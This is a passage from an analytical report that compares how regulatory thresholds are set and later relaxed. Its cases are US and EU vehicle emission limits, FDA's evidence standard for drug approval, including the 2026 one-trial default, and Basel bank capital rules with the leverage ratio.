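Neither 1970 limit held under the scoring scheme. But as in the earlier solvent example, counting relaxations understates what an ambitious limit achieved. The limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile was a 90 percent cut, which implies a starting level of about 4.1 grams, so even the interim limit of 1.5 grams was a cut of about 63 percent.

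### Why the converter arrived anyway

Almost all carmakers fitted converters to their 1975 models, although EPA had suspended the limits the devices were meant to meet. They did so partly because the interim limits were still hard to meet without a converter, especially in California. Lee and colleagues also cite the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who argued in 2002 that carmakers took EPA's deadlines seriously because the agency needed an Act of Congress to delay them.

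Lee and colleagues compared the exhaust limits with a safety rule from the same year. In 1970 federal safety regulators required protection that works without any action by the occupant, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which ran the program, could delay the rule on its own authority. It changed course repeatedly, and they cite experts who judged that it missed the lawmakers' original goals.

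This supports the argument about veto players, but the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because EPA delayed the exhaust limits too. Congress had allowed it to suspend them for no more than a year at a time, so companies had to prepare for the possibility that the next request would fail. Another objection, from Lee and colleagues, is that Gerard and Lave treated the two technologies as a "black-box", when airbags and converters may have posed different problems for carmakers and their suppliers. The airbag rule also gave companies less time.

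Catalyst manufacturers, not car companies, led the development of the core technology for three-way converters. A supplier that hopes to sell a technology has a reason to develop it even while its customers lobby for delay. Earlier work by Lee and colleagues, which used patents to measure invention, also found that the regulation drove innovation in emission control.

By the late 1990s carmakers were willing to accept tighter limits in exchange for predictability. Under the National Low Emission Vehicle program, they could choose to meet limits stricter than the federal ones. Once they opted in, the stricter limits bound them like any other federal requirement. In return, EPA offered stable rules that matched California's more closely. Companies that had once fought each deadline now had engineers, suppliers and factories organized around meeting such limits, and differing state rules had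 become an added cost.

### Leaded gasoline

Lead in gasoline ruins catalytic converters, so the exhaust standards for cars created a need to limit lead as well. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the start of the lead phase-down to 1974, when EPA required unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters. EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest of their gasoline in stages. The lead limit was set late compared with the exhaust standards, since refiners had only a year or two to prepare.

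EPA at first relaxed its limit on lead in gasoline, postponing the step to 0.5 grams per gallon by a year during a gasoline shortage in 1979. The limit was also weak because refiners could average their lead over all the gasoline they made, including unleaded. If half of a refiner's gasoline was unleaded, the other half could contain 1.0 gram per gallon, and if three-quarters was unleaded, the rest could contain 2.0 grams.

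In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits as part of its effort to reduce regulation. Doctors and environmental groups opposed the proposal, citing a national health survey which found that the lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline. That October EPA tightened the rule instead, setting a limit of 1.1 grams that applied to leaded gasoline alone, so total lead would keep falling as older cars left the road. In 1985 it cut the limit to 0.1 gram, effective at the start of 1986.

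The case shows that reopening a limit does not always weaken it. Conditions for resisting relaxation were unusually good because researchers could measure the harm in children's blood, the evidence had grown stronger since the EPA set the limit, and every new car with a converter reduced demand for leaded fuel. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the air in Los Angeles contained 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does today.

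### California's quota for electric cars

Federal law lets California set stricter vehicle limits than the rest of the country if EPA grants it a waiver. In 1990 the state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board, used this power to require large carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. These cars were to make up 2 percent of their sales in the state in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, which had short ranges and expensive batteries.

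The board adopted this threshold eight years before the first quota was due to take effect, so it was set early by almost any definition. The board relaxed it in March 1996, before the quota had taken legal effect but when companies would soon have had to commit to production. It dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent quota for 2003. In 1998 it also changed the measuring rule so that very clean gasoline cars could earn partial credit toward the 10 percent. After carmakers sued and a federal judge blocked the program in 2002, the board postponed the requirement again and allowed more substitutes.

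The quota fits the theory that relaxations cluster around the point when a limit starts to bind. It also shows why early investment may fail to protect a limit. A company that has already designed an electric car still loses money on every sale if customers will not pay what the car costs to make. The equivalent in the earlier example is a filter that costs little to buy but a lot to run.

As batteries improved, the board raised the requirements again, and in 2022 it adopted a rule requiring all new cars sold in the state in 2035 to be electric, hydrogen-powered or, up to a limit, plug-in hybrids. EPA granted a waiver for the rule in December 2024. Six months later President Donald Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking the waiver, and California sued. The Senate had passed the resolution under a procedure that needs only a simple majority, so the rule's defenders could not filibuster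 it.

The federal government also sued California's air regulator on June 16, 2026, as Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*. Only the regulator had to agree to the 1996 relaxation. By 2025, the threat to the limits came from the federal government, because the state needed its permission and a new administration was in power.

### Federal greenhouse-gas standards

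EPA's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles rest on a more general part of the Clean Air Act, which requires the agency to regulate vehicle pollution that endangers the public but sets no numerical limits for greenhouse gases. In 2009 EPA made the required determination that these gases endanger the public, known as the endangerment finding. It set standards for model years 2012 to 2016 in 2010, and stricter ones for 2017 to 2025 in 2012.

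The standards for 2012 to 2016 took effect without first being relaxed. In 2020, under Trump, EPA cut the required yearly improvement from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent, starting with model year 2021. The Biden administration tightened the standards again in 2021 and 2024.

On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles from model year 2012 onward. The repeal took effect on April 20. Jones (2026), in *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*, notes that it did not cover traditional pollutants. The limits on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides that grew out of the 1970 law therefore remained.

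A coalition of states that included Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal in court on March 19. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups also challenged the procedure EPA had followed in June. The litigation has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, reports that in April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions. On July 29 many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA would have to redo part of its analysis. The states' case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

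In *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, Carlson and Burtraw argue that climate policy must keep working long after the coalition that adopted it has lost power, and must also adapt to new information. The greenhouse-gas standards were easy to adapt because any administration willing to go through rulemaking could tighten them, but the same flexibility let a hostile administration remove them.

### Europe's 2035 target

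In 2023 the European Union required carmakers to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to zero by 2035. This would in effect end sales of new gasoline and diesel cars.

Pressure to soften the law came early. In 2025 the EU let carmakers meet that year's interim limit on average over three years instead of in one. This changed how compliance was measured. That December the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed lowering the required 2035 emissions cut from 100 to 90 percent, with carmakers offsetting the remaining 10 percent by other means.

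The Commission's proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. On November 4, 2026, the Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5 percent from 2021 levels by 2035, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Carmakers could use credits for low-carbon European steel to cover up to another 7.5 percentage points. For a fleet that averaged 100 grams per kilometer in 2021, the existing law would allow no emissions in 2035, while the committee's version would allow 12.5 grams from the exhaust, of which steel credits could cover up to 7.5.

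The member states took longer to agree. In June, seven of them urged the Commission not to weaken the rules further, according to Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026). France and Germany had also been blocking each other. In October, France agreed to support looser car rules, and Germany agreed in return to support French demands that public money favor European products (Amelang, *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*, 2026).

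Ireland, chairing the member states' talks, circulated a compromise on December 5. It would set the cut at 90 percent, let 4 percent of vehicles run only on sustainable fuels, and give extra credit for electric cars made in Europe, according to Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*, a Romanian account of a Bloomberg report. It would also drop the duty to offset the remaining 10 percent, according to Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026). Ambassadors were due to discuss the compromise on December 9, and any agreement would still have to be negotiated with the Parliament. As of December 7, 2026, the 100 percent target was still law.

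Theories of veto players usually treat each player's preferences on an issue as fixed, but the Franco-German bargain shows that a government may accept a looser limit it would otherwise reject in exchange for something else it wants.

### Scores

| Limit | Date set | Binding point | First relaxation | Part relaxed | Who relaxed it | Later restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 grams | 1970 | About 1972 | 1973 | Start date, by five years | EPA and Congress | Yes, in 1980 |
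| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 grams | 1970 | About 1972 | 1973 | Start date, then number | EPA, then Congress | Yes, in 1994 |
| Lead in gasoline, 0.5 grams | 1973 | About 1974 | 1979 | Start date, by one year | EPA | Yes, in 1980, and later tightened |
| California's electric car quota | 1990 | About 1996 | 1996 | Start date, then measuring rule | State regulator | Raised later, but Congress revoked the waiver in 2025 |
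| US greenhouse-gas standards | 2010 and 2012 | About 2011 | 2020 | Number, then every part by repeal | EPA | Yes, in 2021, until the 2026 repeal |
| EU 2035 target | 2023 | Already binding, as firms invest in new models | None in law by December 7, 2026 | Number, if the proposal passes | EU legislators, if it passes | Not applicable |

The binding points are estimates, because companies rarely publish the date on which they first spend money to comply.

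### Rival explanations

Cost explains more of this record than timing does. It best explains why the nitrogen oxide limit was relaxed while the hydrocarbon limit was kept, and why California loosened its requirements when batteries were expensive and tightened them again when batteries became cheaper. But cost cannot explain everything, because refiners also had to pay to replace lead, and EPA still ended up with a much tighter lead limit than it had first set.

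Visible harm helps explain the lead case. It may also help explain why the traditional exhaust limits outlasted the greenhouse-gas standards, since people can see smog over their own city, while the benefits of cutting carbon dioxide are spread over the whole world. Visible harm does not explain why hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides were treated differently.

Courts have both helped and hindered attempts to weaken limits. The 1973 ruling made it harder for EPA to refuse a delay, but in 1976 the same appeals court upheld the agency's lead limits after refiners and makers of lead additives challenged them. If judges overturn the 2026 repeal, they will restore a limit that EPA wanted to remove.

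Who could amend the limits mattered most when control of the government changed. The 1970 limits were in a statute, so even relaxing them in 1977 required Congress to vote for new numbers and dates. EPA could repeal its greenhouse-gas standards without a vote in Congress. This difference fits the finding that agencies created by statute had about half the risk of termination that other agencies had, although here too Congress may have written its numbers into law only because clean air was already popular.

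A long lead time seems to have offered little protection. California's quota had eight years and the EU target had twelve, and both came under heavy pressure before their deadlines. But they were also the most ambitious limits in the table, so the comparison is unfair to early adoption. The greenhouse-gas standards allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because EPA demanded fairly similar yearly progress in 2010 and 2012. The standards it set two years ahead had ended before Trump first took office in 2017, but his administration loosened those that ran to 2025.

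## Case history of drug approval standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Since 1962 it has had to reject any new drug whose maker can't provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress imposed this standard on an industry that was already selling thousands of drugs, whereas it gave carmakers a few years' notice of the 1970 exhaust limits. Congress left FDA to decide how much evidence was enough. For decades FDA generally asked for two successful clinical trials, but in 2026 its leaders announced that one would normally do.

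### A standard set after a disaster

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Most of the victims were in other countries, because the FDA had not approved the drug. Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Their most important new requirement was proof of effectiveness, even though the problem with thalidomide had been safety.

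The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its maker claims. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains what makes an investigation well controlled. Researchers should compare patients who take the drug with a suitable control group and limit bias, for example by randomly assigning patients and hiding who received the drug. The 1962 law did not specify a number of trials, but according to the health news site STAT, FDA took it to require two.

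This was a late-set threshold. Companies needed new trials for their next applications, so the standard cost them money almost at once. It also applied to thousands of older drugs that FDA had let companies sell on evidence of safety alone. In 1972 FDA began a similar review of biologics, which are medicines that come from living things, such as vaccines and blood products. With limited exceptions, the agency required their makers to prove effectiveness through controlled clinical studies.

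Makers of older drugs stood to lose existing sales. By the logic of the earlier worked example, few would have accepted such a standard voluntarily, but Congress did not need their agreement.

### What a second trial adds

Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue against requiring two trials but first set out the statistical case for them. Vinay Prasad was then FDA's top regulator of biologics, and Martin Makary was its commissioner. If a drug does nothing, one trial will wrongly show a benefit about 250 times in 10,000 under the usual test. Two independent trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000, because 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625.

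How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs that companies test really work. Let p be the share that work, α the chance that a useless drug passes, and w the chance that a working drug passes. The share of approved drugs that are useless is then

(1 − p)α / [(1 − p)α + pw].

If each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, requiring a second successful trial cuts the chance that an ineffective drug passes from 2.5 percent to 0.0625 percent. It also cuts the chance that a working drug passes from 90 percent to 81 percent.

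| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless share of approvals with one trial | Useless share of approvals with two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |

Drugs that reach large trials have usually passed earlier tests, so most are probably closer to the top row than the bottom one. Requiring a second trial would also lead FDA to reject more working drugs, 19 percent instead of 10 percent in this example. Prasad and Makary cite estimates that a single pivotal trial, meaning one of the main trials behind an approval, costs between $30 million and $150 million, and note that such trials can take years.

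One larger trial can protect against chance just as well as two smaller ones. To match the pair in the example, it would have to meet a significance level of 0.000625 and detect 81 percent of working drugs. By the standard formula for trial size, which uses the points on the normal curve that correspond to these error rates, it would need

(3.23 + 0.88)² / (1.96 + 1.28)² ≈ 1.6

times as many patients as one of the original trials, while the pair needs twice as many. But a large trial can't protect as well against a flaw in its own design. FDA's draft guide makes this point, and adds that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones. Moving from two trials to one is therefore a smaller relaxation if FDA demands stronger results from the trial that remains.

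### Exceptions before 2026

FDA made exceptions long before it changed the default. Its 1988 rules called for broad scientific judgment in applying the standard to drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases. Many patients with such diseases have told FDA that they would accept less certainty for earlier access. So some of the people the standard protects also want it relaxed, whereas people breathing car exhaust had little reason to want looser emission limits.

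*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) lists four special programs for drugs for serious diseases: Fast Track (1988), Priority Review and Accelerated Approval (both 1992), and Breakthrough Therapy (2012). A separate designation for rare-disease drugs ("orphan drugs") dates from 1983.

Accelerated Approval did the most to change what companies had to measure. It lets FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that researchers expect to predict a benefit to patients, such as longer survival. FDA maintains that these drugs must still meet the substantial evidence standard. But the evidence now concerns the surrogate, so FDA relaxed what companies must measure while the wording of the statute stayed the same. If a surrogate predicts poorly, a drug can be approved without helping patients.

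FDA usually expects the company to run another trial after approval to confirm the benefit. But once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish a trial that could end those sales. Congress addressed this form of time inconsistency in December 2022. It allowed FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants approval, while the company still needs it. It also gave FDA a faster way to withdraw drugs whose benefit companies fail to confirm.

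In 1997 Congress relaxed the statute itself, allowing FDA to accept "one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence" when the agency judges them sufficient. According to FDA's notice about the 2026 guide, the agency issued guidance in 1998 that gave examples of acceptable confirmatory evidence, and further drafts in 2019 and 2023. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also encouraged FDA to use "real-world evidence" from sources such as health records, insurance claims and patient registries.

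### One trial as the default

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be FDA's new default. They argued that scientists now understand diseases and drugs well enough for other evidence, such as data on how a drug works or results from similar drugs, to replace a second trial. FDA could still require two trials if, for example, it was unclear how a drug worked or the trial measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome.

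Prasad and Makary anticipated the objection that this was a modest change, since FDA already accepted single trials for many drugs. They disagreed because research in psychology suggests that defaults anchor people and institutions. If they are right, the old default must have restrained FDA even when it made many exceptions.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials also raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Two agency sources told STAT that nobody had consulted FDA's scientific staff about a draft press release on the policy, although Makary said that the staff supported the initiative.

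FDA published the draft guide that June. It describes two ways for a company to succeed with one trial:

- The company can combine an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which would generally come from trials in related diseases or of related drugs.
- If it has no such evidence, it can run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with results from earlier, smaller studies. This trial should typically measure an important outcome, such as death or irreversible harm, in a broad group of patients that includes enough Americans.

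The second route may require little beyond the trial, because companies normally need early results before they start a large trial anyway. FDA also removed a passage from the 2019 draft about one trial being the legal and scientific equivalent of two. Formally, this tightens the standard slightly, since every company that relies on one trial must now supply some confirmatory evidence.

The draft could raise or lower the statistical standard. FDA warns that the usual significance level of 0.025 may be too lenient for a single trial if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. It also says it may accept a weaker result in some circumstances, such as for a rare, fatal disease with no treatment. The draft gives no replacement number for either case. The European Medicines Agency has been more specific. Since 2001, it has accepted single-trial applications if the result is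 "exceptionally compelling" and the statistical evidence is considerably stronger than the usual level, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In September 2026, the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the new default could require FDA to justify any demand for a second trial. Thiokol's managers gave way on the night before Challenger's launch after a similar shift in the burden of proof. FDA's reviewers are in a stronger position than Thiokol was, because they don't work for the companies they review and can still reject an application. But even when they want a second trial, the draft guidance lets the company propose a different single trial that would address their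 concern.

As of early December 2026, the guide was still a draft. The FDA stopped taking formal comments on September 22, and even the final version will not bind the agency or companies. This part of the statute has not changed since 1997, so a later commissioner could restore the two-trial default without asking Congress. Both officials who announced the policy have left the posts they held at the time. Makary resigned earlier in the year, and the White House withdrew a nominee for the job in November (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

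### Counting the trials

Zhang and colleagues measured how FDA's practice had changed before the 2026 announcement. They examined 273 new drugs that FDA approved for 339 uses in three periods and counted the pivotal trials behind each use. When FDA's reviewers had not labeled a trial pivotal, the researchers looked for signs that it had been essential to the decision, such as a detailed discussion of its design. The table covers the 293 uses with complete records.

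| Approved uses | Two or more pivotal trials, 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| In a special program | 75.0% | 52.8% | 38.1% |
| Not in a special program | 82.7% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| With orphan designation | 72.7% | 23.5% | 23.7% |
| Without orphan designation | 81.4% | 73.9% | 69.1% |

The declines among drugs outside the special programs or without orphan designation were not statistically significant. The first orphan figure comes from only 11 approvals, so it is very uncertain.

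Zhang and colleagues thought the overall share fell both because more drugs went through special programs and because FDA accepted fewer trials within them. Special programs accounted for 26 percent of the uses with complete records in the first period and 59 percent in the last. Estimated roughly from their figures, the share with two or more trials would have fallen from 81 percent to about 78 percent if only that mix had changed, and to about 65 percent if only the rates within each group had changed. It actually fell to 53 percent.

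Growth in the programs alone therefore can't explain most of the fall. FDA also came to accept fewer trials for the drugs in them. The mix of drugs may have changed too, since cancer treatments rose from 11 to 27 percent of approved uses, and FDA has long been more willing to accept a single trial for cancer drugs.

Other counts point the same way:

- Nicholas Downing and others, in a 2014 study of 188 drugs that FDA approved between 2005 and 2012, found that 36.8 percent of approved uses rested on a single pivotal trial, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.
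- For cancers that form solid tumors, *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit* found that 158 of 164 approvals backed by randomized trials from 2012 to 2021 relied on just one such trial. Almost three-quarters of these approvals were for additional uses of a drug, so trials in other cancers may have provided some support.
- Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, counted 75 pivotal trials behind the 49 new drugs of 2020. Nearly half of the trials used a surrogate as a primary endpoint. More than half of the drugs had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

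In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of supporting studies was one. These data are weak evidence that the Cures Act caused the change, because they include only one year before the Act, and Zhang and colleagues found that the decline had begun long before.

A count of trials also doesn't reflect changes in the trials themselves. For drugs outside the special programs, the median total number of patients in a use's pivotal trials more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740. The share of all approved uses with at least one trial lasting six months rose from 26 to 46 percent. But the share supported only by trials with no comparison group also rose, from 4 to 17 percent. These trials are particularly weak evidence when patients' conditions vary a lot without treatment.

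### Erosion or adjustment

Critics think these changes weaken approval standards. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, argued in 2026 that FDA should hold all new products to rigorous and consistent standards. Companies have an interest in running fewer trials, and pressure to relax the standards continues. In November, RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reported that commenters on FDA's statistical advice for rare-disease trials supported flexibility, and a few wanted the agency to reconsider its focus on randomized trials.

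Deadlines are another source of pressure. Since 1992, companies have paid FDA fees to help fund its reviews, and in return the agency has aimed to finish them by target dates. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. This suggests that a deadline can weaken a review even when the standard stays the same. But difficult applications may also take reviewers right up to the deadline, which could explain some of the pattern. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* describes research from 2026 that found outside influence on FDA's decisions is hard to measure.

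As further evidence that weaker requirements may have consequences, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the FDA was more likely to issue safety warnings after approval for drugs that had gone through Accelerated Approval or Priority Review. However, these programs are for serious diseases, where doctors and patients may reasonably accept more dangerous drugs. The warnings also provide little evidence about whether the drugs worked, which is what a second trial mainly tests.

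Supporters see the same history as a justified adjustment. If a disease affects only a few hundred people, there may not be enough patients for two good trials. And if one trial shows that a drug greatly reduces deaths, it may be unethical to give some patients a placebo in another. Companies now also have to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to switch outcomes unnoticed.

Prasad and Makary's main example of success is imatinib, a leukemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 because of its effect on blood counts. National cancer data later showed that deaths fell dramatically as doctors adopted it. Imatinib shows that a surrogate can predict a real benefit, but one outstanding drug can't show how often surrogates do so. Prasad and Makary also note that many drugs approved under the two-trial default later proved unsafe or ineffective. They don't compare how often this happened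 with one trial and with two, so the failures are not evidence that a second trial adds little.

The case for adjustment is strongest for the exceptions that FDA made before 2026, because most of them were for serious or rare diseases, and weaker for the new one-trial default. AJMC notes that the drugs most likely to be affected are for common diseases, since FDA was already approving many drugs for cancer and rare diseases after one trial. Companies can usually find enough patients with a common disease for a second trial. A better understanding of biology could still justify the change, but an expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* thought it was inconsistent with FDA's recent decisions to reject drugs and ask for more evidence.

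The best test would compare drugs the FDA approved based on one trial with drugs for similar diseases it approved based on two, and check how often each group later failed in a large independent trial. If the single-trial drugs failed no more often, the FDA would have been right to stop asking for a second trial.

### Scores

| Entry | The statute's words | FDA's two-trial practice |
|---|---|---|
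| Date set | 1962 | After 1962, as FDA interpreted the law |
| Binding point | 1962, for companies already selling drugs | The first applications under the new law |
| First relaxation | 1997 | By 1988, when FDA's rules called for more flexibility for grave diseases |
| Part relaxed | Standard of proof, to one trial plus confirmatory evidence | Measuring rule, through surrogate endpoints, and number of trials |
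| Who relaxed it | Congress | FDA |
| Later restored | No | No, but Congress tightened the rules on confirmatory trials in 2022 |

The statute's definition lasted 35 years after it began to bind, while EPA suspended the 1970 exhaust limits within three years of their adoption. A threshold set late, after a disaster, can therefore outlast one set a few years ahead. But the comparison overstates the drug law's durability, because carmakers who wanted a permanently looser limit had to ask Congress to change a number, whereas FDA could relax its demands without changing the phrase "substantial evidence". By the time Congress changed the definition, about a fifth of approved uses already had fewer than two pivotal trials. None of these studies counts trials before 1995, so FDA's practice may have loosened much earlier, or may never have been as uniform as its reputation suggests.

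Past investment by companies also protected this standard less than it protected exhaust limits. A carmaker that has developed a catalytic converter can fit it to next year's models, but a drug company must pay for two new trials for each new drug.

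## Case history of bank capital requirements

A bank pays for its capital requirement every year, much as a drug company pays for new trials with every new drug. Capital is the money that shareholders have put into the bank, plus the profits it has kept. The bank never has to repay this money, so capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank has loans and securities worth 100, funded by 8 of capital and 92 of borrowing. If its assets fall to 95, shareholders lose 5 and the bank can still repay everyone, but if they fall to 90, the bank has 2 less than it owes.

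Banks usually prefer to borrow more and hold less capital, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. A bank with less capital can charge slightly lower interest on loans than its rivals or pay its shareholders more, and the extra risk is hard to notice as long as few borrowers default. Competitive pressure and normalization of deviance can therefore both weaken capital requirements. Complying also involves little sunk investment, since a bank can return spare capital to shareholders by buying back shares. If the lock-in argument is right, banks should keep asking for looser requirements long after they have complied.

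### Basel I

The Basel Committee is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from major economies, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee wanted an international agreement partly to remove the competitive inequality that differing national rules created. In July 1988 it released the Basel Capital Accord, now known as Basel I. The accord required banks to have capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and almost every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it.

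A risk weight is the share of an asset that counts toward the requirement. If a bank holds amounts A₁, A₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it needs capital of

8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …).

Basel I set the weights itself. The table applies them to an invented bank.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 20 | 50% | 10 |
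| Business loans | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 70% on average | 70 |

This bank needs 8 percent of 70, or 5.6.

The weights were crude. A loan to a large, stable company counted the same as a loan to a struggling restaurant, so a bank could earn more by making riskier loans without needing more capital. The committee acknowledged in the accord, which BIS publishes, that the rules dealt mainly with the risk of borrowers failing to pay, and that supervisors needed to take account of other risks, notably changes in interest rates.

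### How the weights came to depend on banks' own models

The committee extended the rules to trading losses in 1996, as the Bundesbank's *Basel framework* notes, and let banks with approved models calculate those losses themselves. Basel II, agreed in 2004, did the same for loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default and use it in a formula that set the loan's risk weight. This was a sensible response to the crudeness of Basel I, but it gave banks a large role in measuring their own risk.

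Suppose the hypothetical bank's models give its assets an average weight of 40 percent instead of 70. For every 100 of assets, it now needs 3.2 of capital (8 percent of 40) instead of 5.6. Its required capital has fallen by 43 percent, although it holds the same assets and the required ratio is still 8 percent. To allow the same reduction openly under the old weights, regulators would have had to cut the ratio to about 4.6 percent.

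Lower weights could be accurate if a bank's loans were safer than Basel I's weights implied. Mariathasan and Merrouche's *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013) tested this with 115 banks from 21 developed countries, all of which eventually received approval to use models for their loans. A bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets was lower after approval. The difference remained after controlling for the types of loans each bank held, and neither flawed modeling nor better measurement could fully explain it.

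The version of *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* published in 2014 reports that the fall in risk weights was especially large among banks with little capital, which had the most to gain from low weights. But banks could choose when to apply for approval, and some may have applied when they expected their portfolios to become safer. The study also had to infer misreporting from the weights and the banks' characteristics.

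Evidence from Germany is stronger, because German banks moved to models in stages and researchers could track individual loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues estimated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

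An error of that size greatly affects the capital a bank holds against a fairly safe loan. Under the Basel II formula for business loans, with its standard assumptions about losses and repayment dates, a 0.5 percent chance of default within a year gives a risk weight of about 70 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent, the weight should be about 92 percent, and if it is 1.5 percent, about 106 percent. A bank using the 0.5 percent estimate would therefore hold between a quarter and a third less capital than the formula requires for the true risk.

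Honest modelers could have made some of these errors, since a model built on data from calm years will underpredict defaults in a crisis. Accounts of the Challenger disaster also disagree about whether it resulted from a mistake or a gamble, but for the banks, interest rates offer some evidence. According to the 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights but higher interest rates, and they defaulted more often. Banks apparently charged borrowers for a risk that they did not fully report to their supervisors.

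### The leverage ratio as a backstop

The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without risk weights. Because it doesn't depend on the bank's own risk models, it limits how far optimistic weights can reduce the bank's capital. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes it as a "back-up and a sense check" for those models.

With an 8 percent risk-weighted rule and a 3 percent leverage ratio, the leverage ratio becomes the stricter requirement once the average weight falls below 37.5 percent, because 8 percent of 37.5 is 3. The invented bank, at 40 percent, is just above that point. If its models brought the average down to 25 percent, the risk-weighted rule would require only 2, but the bank would still need 3. (Real rules count different kinds of capital toward the two requirements, which the example ignores.)

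A leverage ratio also has a drawback. It treats a government bond like a risky business loan, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to sell the bond and keep the loan. Which ratio better predicts bank failure seems to depend on the risk of a crisis. An early version of *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, which studied bank failures from 2007 to 2010, found that for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, but the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high. For banks outside Basel II, the two ratios performed about equally well in both conditions.

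After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a 3 percent leverage ratio to its rules. In 2014, American regulators adopted a stricter "enhanced" version for the country's eight largest and most interconnected banks, requiring 5 percent for each parent company and 6 percent for its insured bank subsidiaries. The rule was to take effect in January 2018, which gave banks nearly four years to prepare, although many had to plan their balance sheets around it well before then.

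Congress eased the rule in May 2018, less than five months after it took effect. Congress told regulators to exclude certain central bank deposits from the calculation for custody banks, which mainly hold securities for investors. In April 2020, as the pandemic disrupted financial markets, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) temporarily excluded Treasury bonds and central bank deposits from the calculation for all large bank holding companies. The Fed let this exemption expire as scheduled on March 31, 2021, although banks wanted an extension. NASA's managers, by contrast, kept renewing their launch waivers, perhaps because they had their own schedule to meet.

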